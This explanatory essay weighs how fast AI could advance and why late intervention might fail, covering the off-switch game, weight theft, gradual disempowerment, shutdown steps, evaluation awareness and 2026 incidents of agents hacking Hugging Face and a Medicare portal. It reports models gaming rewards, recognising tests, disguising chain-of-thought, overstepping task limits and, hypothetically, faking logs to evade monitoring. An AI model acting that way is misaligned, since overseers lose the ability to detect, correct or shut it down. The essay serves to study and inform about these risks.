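The most likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research went to the final training of its models, and the rest went to experiments. An AI researcher that can design an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the chips to run it. If there were ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting.

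Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes the first step ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making the first step another ten times cheaper saves less than $5 million more. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which research speeds up while AI works through the steps it is good at, then slows down at the step it cannot improve. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

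The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise the point about diminishing returns, and there is historical evidence for it. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Many improvements to AI software have also worked best in very large training runs, so progress might stall if the runs stopped growing. AI companies may struggle to get enough chips, electricity or money to keep expanding them. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

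These are reasons to expect a limit, but we can't tell from them how far away it is. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months, but it was not confident, since its view had changed several times as new information came in. Money may also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce more capable AI. This is slower than improving software, but it relieves the shortages that would otherwise stop the software loop.

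AI may also be getting better at the parts of research that people expected to be hardest for it, such as choosing what to try next. This is usually the skill critics have in mind when they say AI lacks research taste. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This is weak evidence because Anthropic evaluated its own models.

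Forecasts remain far apart. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, whether growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. The typical expert gave it a 20% chance and the typical superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and an AI that could build its successor might do so slowly.

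Sceptics of an intelligence explosion should change their minds if several new models in a row each raised research productivity by more than 15% per ECI point, or if progress kept accelerating at a company whose staff and supply of chips had stopped growing. A steady fall in the generation time would also count against their view, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report it. People who expect an explosion should become more doubtful if capability rose by another 10 or 15 ECI points and the pace of research did not change, or if companies gave AI far more of the work and found that their AI researchers were idle while their chips were busy.

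### From capability to a changed world

AI could become extremely good at AI research without becoming as good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only narrow capabilities. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems millions of times. Checking whether a teacher handled a difficult class well is much harder. A fast loop might therefore produce major advances in mathematics and software while most other work changes slowly, at least until the narrow system discovers better ways to learn.

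Even a broadly capable AI would not change much until people used it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. Each stage moves at its own speed, and faster invention does little to speed up adoption in institutions such as hospitals and courts.

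Electricity is their best example. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came almost forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. It took this long because people had to work out how to use the motors, and because existing factories still had years of use left. The quality of the motors had little to do with the delay.

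Mistakes slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software that was supposed to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital will sensibly want long trials before it trusts another system, and faster AI research won't speed up the collection of trial data, which depends on how often patients fall ill.

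Current figures fit this forecast well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI capability rose enormously over that period. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The revenue of AI companies has been roughly tripling each year, so many people are paying for AI, but most have not reorganised their firms around it.

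The figures are weaker evidence about the future. Electricity needed wires, whereas AI is available to anyone with a computer and an internet connection. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the reorganising that took factory owners forty years, or new firms could start with AI and drive out the old ones. Executives were forecasting the effects of the systems they knew, and most probably had little reason to think about systems that could do someone's whole job. Still, anyone who expects fast adoption has to explain why the obstacles that have slowed it will disappear. Even new firms need permits, customers' trust and, in many industries, buildings.

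Slow adoption might even slow the growth of capability. Each larger model costs more to train, and if AI adds little to the economy, the money will eventually run out. So far, investors have mostly paid in advance, expecting later profits. If they came to believe Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, they would invest less, which would weaken the self-improvement loop.

### Effects that need no adoption

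The argument from slow adoption applies to uses of AI that need many people to cooperate, but some uses need only one person. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need the hospital to adopt AI. The Indian Express notes that AI agents hacked into organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026. The victims' own caution about AI did not protect them. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to benefit from doing so. But organisations have to adopt the repairs too. A hospital that takes three years to approve new software is also slow to install the defence, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

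The self-improvement loop similarly needs adoption by only a handful of AI companies, whose staff are the keenest users of AI and can start using a new model before its release. Anthropic's code and METR's study suggest that adoption there takes months. A government or company with a large lead could also gain great power by using AI itself, whatever others do. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a fast acceleration, even a small technical lead could become a large one.

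Slow adoption would protect people from some dangers much better than from others. It gives society years to notice that an AI teacher or judge does harm, and to change course. It offers little protection from a system that becomes dangerous inside the company building it, or in the hands of a single attacker. This weakens *AI as Normal Technology* as an answer to the argument about timing, which is mostly about systems of this kind. But even a very bad cyberattack would change the world much less than the industrial revolution did. Anyone arguing that AI could change civilisation quickly has to explain how hacking or research inside a few companies would lead to that. The more physical-world steps the explanation involves, the more Narayanan and Kapoor's delays apply to it.

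Evidence could also change minds on both sides of this question. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would look doubtful if the share of executives seeing no effect fell from nine in ten to, say, half within two years, and national productivity rose to match. It would look even more doubtful if hospitals, courts or power companies began letting AI make serious decisions without the usual years of trials, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most caution there. People who expect rapid change should reconsider if AI has been able to do most office work as well as a person for five years and most firms still report little effect. If AI systems keep getting better at breaking into networks but the harm from cyberattacks stays about the same, defenders are keeping up.

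## Why an intervention made late could fail

Rapid change would be much less worrying if people could always undo it, but they might be unable to for three separate reasons. An AI system could resist correction, copies of it could spread to places nobody can reach, or people could hand over so much to AI that they no longer had the power to overrule it. Preventing one of these doesn't necessarily prevent the others. For example, thieves can copy an obedient model, and a society can lose the power to overrule AI even if no model is stolen or disobeys.

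### A system with a reason to resist

An AI system could resist a shutdown even without fearing death, because preventing interruptions helps with almost any task. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell used a small mathematical model to look for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone.

In the model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to give the person what they want, but it isn't sure what that is.

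Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the person knows whether the action is good, while the robot is unsure.

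If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. If they are wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. If they are wrong more often than that, the robot would serve them better by ignoring them. The table also shows a robot that is 95% sure the action is good.

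| | Robot 60% sure | Robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waiting, person never wrong | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waiting, person wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Waiting, person wrong 40% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

The more confident robot should wait for the person's decision only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time, and few people are that reliable. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is never wrong. So a robot can lose its reason to accept correction as it learns more about what people want, or because its designers accidentally made it overconfident.

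The incentive reverses if the robot has some other aim. Suppose training has produced a robot that gets 10 from the action whether the person likes it or not. A perfect supervisor would stop it 40% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 10. The robot does better by disabling the switch if it loses less than 4 by doing so. It has a similar reason to stop developers from retraining it to be more cooperative. Developers therefore have to make a system willing to accept correction before it can stop them.

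Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, fears that current methods produce the wrong kind of system. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that training rewards AI models for high scores and that they increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A developer who sees less cheating after a correction therefore can't be sure that the correction worked.

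The off-switch game leaves out most of what makes supervision difficult. It models a single decision, in which the switch works and the person sees the AI's plan. A real AI agent may take thousands of actions an hour, and it could cause its supervisor to make more mistakes by choosing what to show them. The game also does not show that today's AI systems reason like the one it models, or how to train a system that has the right aim and the right amount of doubt.

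Developers can also keep the off switch out of the system's reach. This safeguard doesn't depend on giving the system the right aims. They can store the passwords needed to shut it down on separate computers and keep activity logs that it cannot edit. This protection weakens as AI gets better at breaking into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over the machines running their own evaluation.

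### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a service, but it cannot recall model weights that other people have already copied. Weights can get out through theft, by accident, or because the developer publishes them. CFG, a European research centre, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a company may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it. Even if the company then decides not to release the model, somebody could steal it. CFG gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which spread without Meta intending it.

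Safety training doesn't solve the problem of published or stolen weights, because whoever has them can train the model again. Researchers have removed safeguards from a model for as little as $200, according to CFG. The essay *We're not ready* argues that if a stolen model became widely available, it would be hard to rule out later improvements that made it more dangerous. The last chance to prevent harm could therefore pass while the model still looks harmless. For example, if someone publishes weights in March and someone else finds a way in September to turn the model into an expert hacker, the last chance to prevent that was in March.

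Some people use the term "governance window" for the period when only a few companies have the best models, because a government still knows whom to regulate then. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones in August 2026, and said the gap had been about the same for several years. If so, leading companies can stay ahead indefinitely, but any particular capability remains exclusive to them for only about six months. A law to keep a dangerous capability off the internet would have to take effect within that time, and theft of the model could end that period at once.

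The gap could also narrow. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually let cheap models catch up. In its main example, doubling the computing power used to train a model cuts the avoidable part of its error in predicting text by about 10%. Better chips and methods give a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 about 3.9 times as much effective computing power each year. A leading company also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year, so its effective computing power grows about 14-fold a year. On these figures, the leader's advantage in accuracy grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is less than half its peak.

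This is weak evidence about the most dangerous systems. Gundlach and colleagues' model assumes that AI learns to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from the results of its own attempts, or to training on text that AI has written. AI companies now rely heavily on both. Their real-world data is also mixed, since models that are cheap to run have been catching up quickly but comparisons by size were inconclusive.

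Astral Codex Ten expresses only mild concern about an open model taking over, provided that the leading companies have their own models under control, because defenders would then have AI about six months more advanced than the attackers'. This is a good argument against treating every release of model weights as a catastrophe. But no developer yet knows how to guarantee that its own models are under control. Defenders would also have to use their better AI in time, and slow adopters such as hospitals might not.

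The obvious remedy is to have security for the weights in place before training a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and to test the model before publishing anything. Security also depends on where the model runs. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that weights on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's computers around the world seem impossible to protect from a foreign state's spies, but that a company has at least some chance of protecting a model it uses only internally. A company may therefore have to give up revenue from its best model to keep the ability to withdraw it.

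### Why a late pause could fail

Christiano thinks companies could fail to avoid these dangers if they wait until a model looks alarming before pausing. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel published in November 2026, he argued that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms now and resume only once they can protect their models and research secrets.

Suppose a company's AI researchers produce a much better model in March, and tests in April suggest that it is deceiving its supervisors. The company stops work, but in May a rival government steals the model, ignores the warning and continues developing it. The company must now either stay paused while the rival pulls ahead with the same dangerous model, or resume work it believes is unsafe. If it had paused a year earlier, the rival could have stolen only a weaker model, and the company could have spent the year improving its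 security.

This argument works even if the AI is completely obedient while it is on the company's computers, and even if rivals are far behind. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up through their own research, even during a long pause, but he takes theft seriously because it could remove a large lead overnight.

A thief would still need computer chips. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a stolen model could do harm almost immediately. Continuing its rapid improvement would be harder, because AI research needs many experiments. A thief with few chips might therefore take months to move past the stolen model, which would give the company and its government some time to respond. Christiano's argument is strongest when the thief is a state with its own large data centres, or when the stolen model could already do great harm without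 further improvement.

The argument also depends on companies being able to make good use of an early pause. *We're not ready* warns that improving information security won't be quick. Research secrets may be even harder to protect than model weights, since employees who change companies can take ideas with them. If the security work would take five years, a six-month pause would achieve little by itself, though it would still be better to start that work now than after a dangerous model exists.

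Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano has long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the interview in a personal capacity, now puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. The case for securing models before they become dangerous does not depend on his forecast, because a company that expects a dangerous model in ten years should still finish the security work before training it.

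### Losing power gradually

People could also lose control gradually, without a theft, a rebellion or any other sudden event. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People who are needed can strike, resign or refuse an order, which gives them influence even when nobody asks for their opinion.

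If AI did most work more cheaply than people, citizens would have less influence over their government. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If machines also did the work of the police and army, officials would no longer have to worry that their officers might refuse to fire on a crowd. The companies could use their wealth to shape laws, which could make them wealthier still. Citizens might still vote, but they would find it increasingly hard to make anyone carry out what they voted for.

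Replacing an entrenched technology such as the petrol car is expensive, but voters, workers and customers can still push for it. Under gradual disempowerment, people also lose the means of pushing for change.

Making AI obedient would not prevent this, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Obedience might even speed up the process, because owners would trust obedient AI with important decisions sooner. According to Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper worries relatively little about a rogue superintelligence and considers gradual disempowerment the more likely danger. He fears that a handful of companies will use powerful AI in ways that leave the public weakened, and he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Halting it would be risky, because the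 problem in the off-switch game would remain unsolved, but he is right that an owner's control over AI is different from the public's.

Opting out alone is also hard. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a country that keeps human generals may fear a faster enemy. In *AI #197* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reports that many people in a recent debate opposed handing the future over to AI, and that many recognised how strong the pressure to do so would be. He thinks that once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, every known alternative looks worse in some way. Anyone who opposes the handover therefore needs a plan for avoiding it.

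The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how strong its effect would be. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies, although most of them no longer work. But the officials and soldiers in those democracies are still people, so pensioners may be a poor guide to a country where AI does those jobs. If AI spreads through hospitals and courts as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will also have decades to notice what is happening and change course.

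The case for acting before the danger is clear is therefore weaker here than for theft, where a single night could decide the outcome. But none of the many small steps is obviously the one to refuse. Governments could agree on some limits beforehand, such as keeping people in charge of the use of force. They could also require hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI, so that their staff keep the necessary skills. Casper favours taxes and regulation to keep the leading AI companies in check.

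### Whether there is only one attempt

Some researchers go further and argue from irreversibility that developers must succeed at the first critical attempt, meaning the first time they run a system that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if its aims were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot learn from a weak system's misbehaviour everything that a stronger one would do. If their methods fail on the stronger system, nobody will be able to improve them afterwards.

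*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises behind MIRI's view. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. It also argues that AI could pass quickly through the range in which people can still compete with it. Within a single year, for example, AI went from losing to the weakest professional players of the board game Go to beating all the strongest.

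Go is unusually well suited to rapid progress because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Language models have for years been better than people at some tasks and worse at others. But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. According to Reed (2026), who interviewed him, Irving thinks that the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

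The word "first" is slightly misleading, because every attempt that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe is critical. Suppose developers run 50 systems, each with a 1% chance of causing one. The first system will very probably be safe, yet the chance that at least one of the 50 causes a catastrophe is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). If developers instead learn enough from each success to halve the risk of the next attempt, the total risk stays below 2%. The first attempt matters most if it is much riskier than the rest, which is likely when developers have no experience with systems of that kind.

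Not every failure would be fatal. Mowshowitz lists several ways in which an AI system that had seized control of its own evaluation might not go on to take over the world. It might stop once it had its reward or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many people doubt such an incident could grow into a takeover, and that this doubt explains much of the disagreement. If capability rises in small steps, developers may see several survivable failures before they build a system that could cause an unsurvivable one.

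The claim about the first critical attempt is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds only if capability jumps past the range where failures are survivable, or if people learn the wrong lessons from failures in that range. The argument about timing requires only a weaker claim, that at some point a failure would be unrecoverable and people may not know beforehand which system will reach that point.

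### Whether people could simply cut the power

AI runs on computers that need electricity, and people control the power stations. Anyone who thinks AI could escape control has to explain why people would not switch off the data centres. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how this would work in the United States. It treats cutting the electricity as the last of six steps because that step is the least precise and most expensive.

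| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Cut its network access and passwords | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own computers |
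| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup generators start, or the system is running abroad |

One of these failures might happen by chance, but a capable AI system could try to cause several at once. Colgan and colleagues describe a firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new passwords for itself. It also sends the firm false activity logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

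Cutting the power could still help when the AI is running on computers that people can identify. But Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. The most realistic route is a court order, which takes time. On two recent occasions, data centres also kept running on backup power after losing grid power.

In a national emergency, a government might ignore the legal obstacles, but it would still have to find the right buildings and stop the generators. If the AI could copy itself to other computers faster than officials could find it and order a shutdown, cutting the power probably wouldn't work. Colgan and colleagues say most of their analysis assumes the AI could not copy itself that fast.

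The objection is therefore right about many systems, including most of today's, as long as somebody has prepared the shutdown. Governments could settle the legal authority for it, keep a list of the relevant data centres and practise turning off their backup power. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) that the proposed FRONTIER Act would create an emergency shutdown authority in the United States. But Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

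### Resistance from institutions, and partial control

Armies, courts, companies and local governments would also resist an AI takeover. An AI system could defeat one company's security and still face thousands of organisations that don't take orders from that company. If it needed human help, it would have to trust people who could change their minds or report it. Casper also disputes Shapira's view of how far intelligence can rise. If the most capable possible AI is only moderately better at strategy than a good general staff, the number of institutions opposing it matters a great deal.

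Christiano replies that the institutions might not agree on what they were fighting. In his lectures, as reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government suddenly ordered companies to shut down their AI, an ordinary person might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or the government was abusing its power. BetaKit (2026) reports from the same lectures that getting people to agree to a shutdown could be difficult when rivals would keep using AI.

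People would be less confused if they already knew who could order a shutdown, what evidence that person needed and how to check that an order was genuine. Thousands of institutions can resist effectively if they know what to do, but they might take weeks to work it out from scratch. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeover would be easy, and also a reason to organise the resistance beforehand.

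Control can also be partial. A company might lose track of one copy of a model while still controlling the rest, or a government might lose control of the software but not the chips. There may be no moment when everyone can see that control is gone, which makes the point of no return hard to date. Growing dependence on AI can still bring it closer. Officials can shut down a dangerous system and look for every copy if their country's hospitals can work without AI for a month, but they may leave it running if the hospitals can manage for only an hour.

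## Whether a warning would come in time

If nobody can predict when the point of no return will come, people have to rely on signs that it is approaching. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before it acts.

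If a government commissions a two-year study of whether AI agents can break into company networks, hardly anyone will be using the models it examined by the time the study comes out. Collingridge had a similar worry about cars, but cars stayed roughly the same while people were learning about them.

Governments can seek evidence rather than wait for it, by paying for tests or requiring companies to report incidents, and they can repeal a reporting rule if it proves useless. The dilemma is harder to resolve for expensive safeguards, which few people will support until they have seen something alarming.

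### An event that would convince everyone

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that no event would make everyone agree it was time to act. He cited an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were sitting. Of the students who were alone, 75% acted, but most of those whose companions stayed calm did nothing. Yudkowsky thought they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a person.

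*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes such an alarm from a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. An AI system trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. A fire alarm could be harmless. An AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be one if people widely agreed that AGI would soon follow. People have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones of this kind, but AI has passed them all without producing general agreement that AGI was near.

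People were right to stay calm in some of these cases. Chess programs beat the world champion decades ago, and AGI did not follow soon after. This still supports Yudkowsky's point, because people found out only later which milestones mattered. His argument is less convincing as a claim that nobody will act. Only a few companies and governments need to act on a warning about the most capable AI models, just as the owner of a building can order people out without first persuading all of them that there is a fire.

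They could also choose the warning signs in advance. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought human-level AI was a long way off, proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply to him, asks whether there would be ample time between the canaries collapsing and AGI. If a canary collapses two years before the danger arrives and the safeguards take five years, the warning comes three years too late. Whoever chooses the signs therefore has to estimate how long the safeguards will take, then pick signs that would appear at least that far ahead of the danger.

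AI companies now have written thresholds that serve a similar purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decided on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and began releasing it two days later with additional protections. By late October it was also selling GPT-6.1 Terra, another Critical-level model, for half the price of the previous Terra.

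OpenAI recognised the warning sign and strengthened its safeguards. But it also set the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. An outsider can't easily tell from the speed of the release whether the company had prepared well or set itself an easy standard.

A warning sign may also give very little notice. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A plan to start preparing once models succeeded occasionally would have left no time to prepare.

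Some measures of AI ability have also stopped working at the top of their range. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a government had agreed to act when AI could do a month's work by itself, it could not use METR's tasks to tell when that had happened.

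### When a model recognises a test

A good test result is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP, warns that models can behave differently when they are being tested than when they are in use. Evaluators call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its work whenever it could get away with it. A harmless model always passes the developer's test. A dangerous one always passes if it recognises the test, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't.

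| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2% |
| Half of the time | 60% | 6% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned nothing. In the middle row, it can learn more by running more tests. If the model has an independent 50% chance of recognising each of ten tests, it will pass all ten less than 1% of the time. But running more tests doesn't help if the same clue gives every test away, or if the model behaves well whenever it isn't sure whether it is being tested.

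In practice, models often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model for deception and sabotage. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at high effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

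Anthropic examines a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. It found that recognising a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how recognition changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a rate of 43% would matter little if the model only became more polite, but a great deal if it was hiding sabotage.

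As a partial check, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and counted the actions flagged as seriously misaligned, such as deleting data without permission. The count fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a drop of 53%. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, the drop was about 57%. So the test recognition that the models expressed does not explain the improvement, although they may also have recognised tests without saying so.

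Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world, and the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so perhaps it would have been more careful in the real world. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then took real actions outside their task.

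### Good conduct while weak

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a more serious version of this problem, called the treacherous turn. An AI system with harmful aims has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because its developers would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved. That reason disappears once the system is too strong to stop. Until then, its record looks just like a safe system's, and the record may even improve as the system gets better at working out what its developers want to see.

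A treacherous turn requires a system with lasting aims that can plan around its own weakness. Models often recognise tests, but this does not show that any current model is planning in this way. Good conduct can also disappear as capability grows even if the model was never pretending. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could pursue a goal over long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying, including by looking for ways round it. The earlier models may have respected limits partly because they gave up easily, and tests of them would not have shown what a more persistent model would do.

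OpenAI had returned the persistent model to limited internal use with tighter controls. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company believes that using a model reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss. This is a good reason to introduce models gradually, but it also means that some warnings will come only after people have started using the model.

Developers therefore also monitor models as they work, partly by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is less useful if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow odd instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (chunks of text), GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These tests measure how well a model can disguise its reasoning when told to, but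 not whether it would do so otherwise.

OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the limit was. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. That may still be within the limit, but a limit is easy to move if it isn't stated as a number.

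### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. A month before the attack, an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

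| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents were supposed to do | Hacking exercises | Research on government health spending |
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
| Time from first access to OpenAI learning of it | 9 days | At least 6 weeks |

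OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and four days after Hugging Face announced it. There had been an earlier sign. By 4 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had caused an outage on one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and resumed the tests. The attack began six days later. OpenAI and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August.

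The Medicare incident did less damage but took longer to come to light. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the agent gained access to three more government systems when it had trouble finding information. The portal held only combined statistics, not individual patients' records. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident. Slow detection explains only part of that delay, because even if OpenAI learned of the incident on the last day of August, it took another ten days to tell the government.

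The quieter incident took longer to come to light. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents and made it public, which gave OpenAI a reason to investigate. The Medicare agent was a single agent reading health statistics, and it caused no obvious harm. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a system trying to avoid notice would presumably behave more like the Medicare agent.

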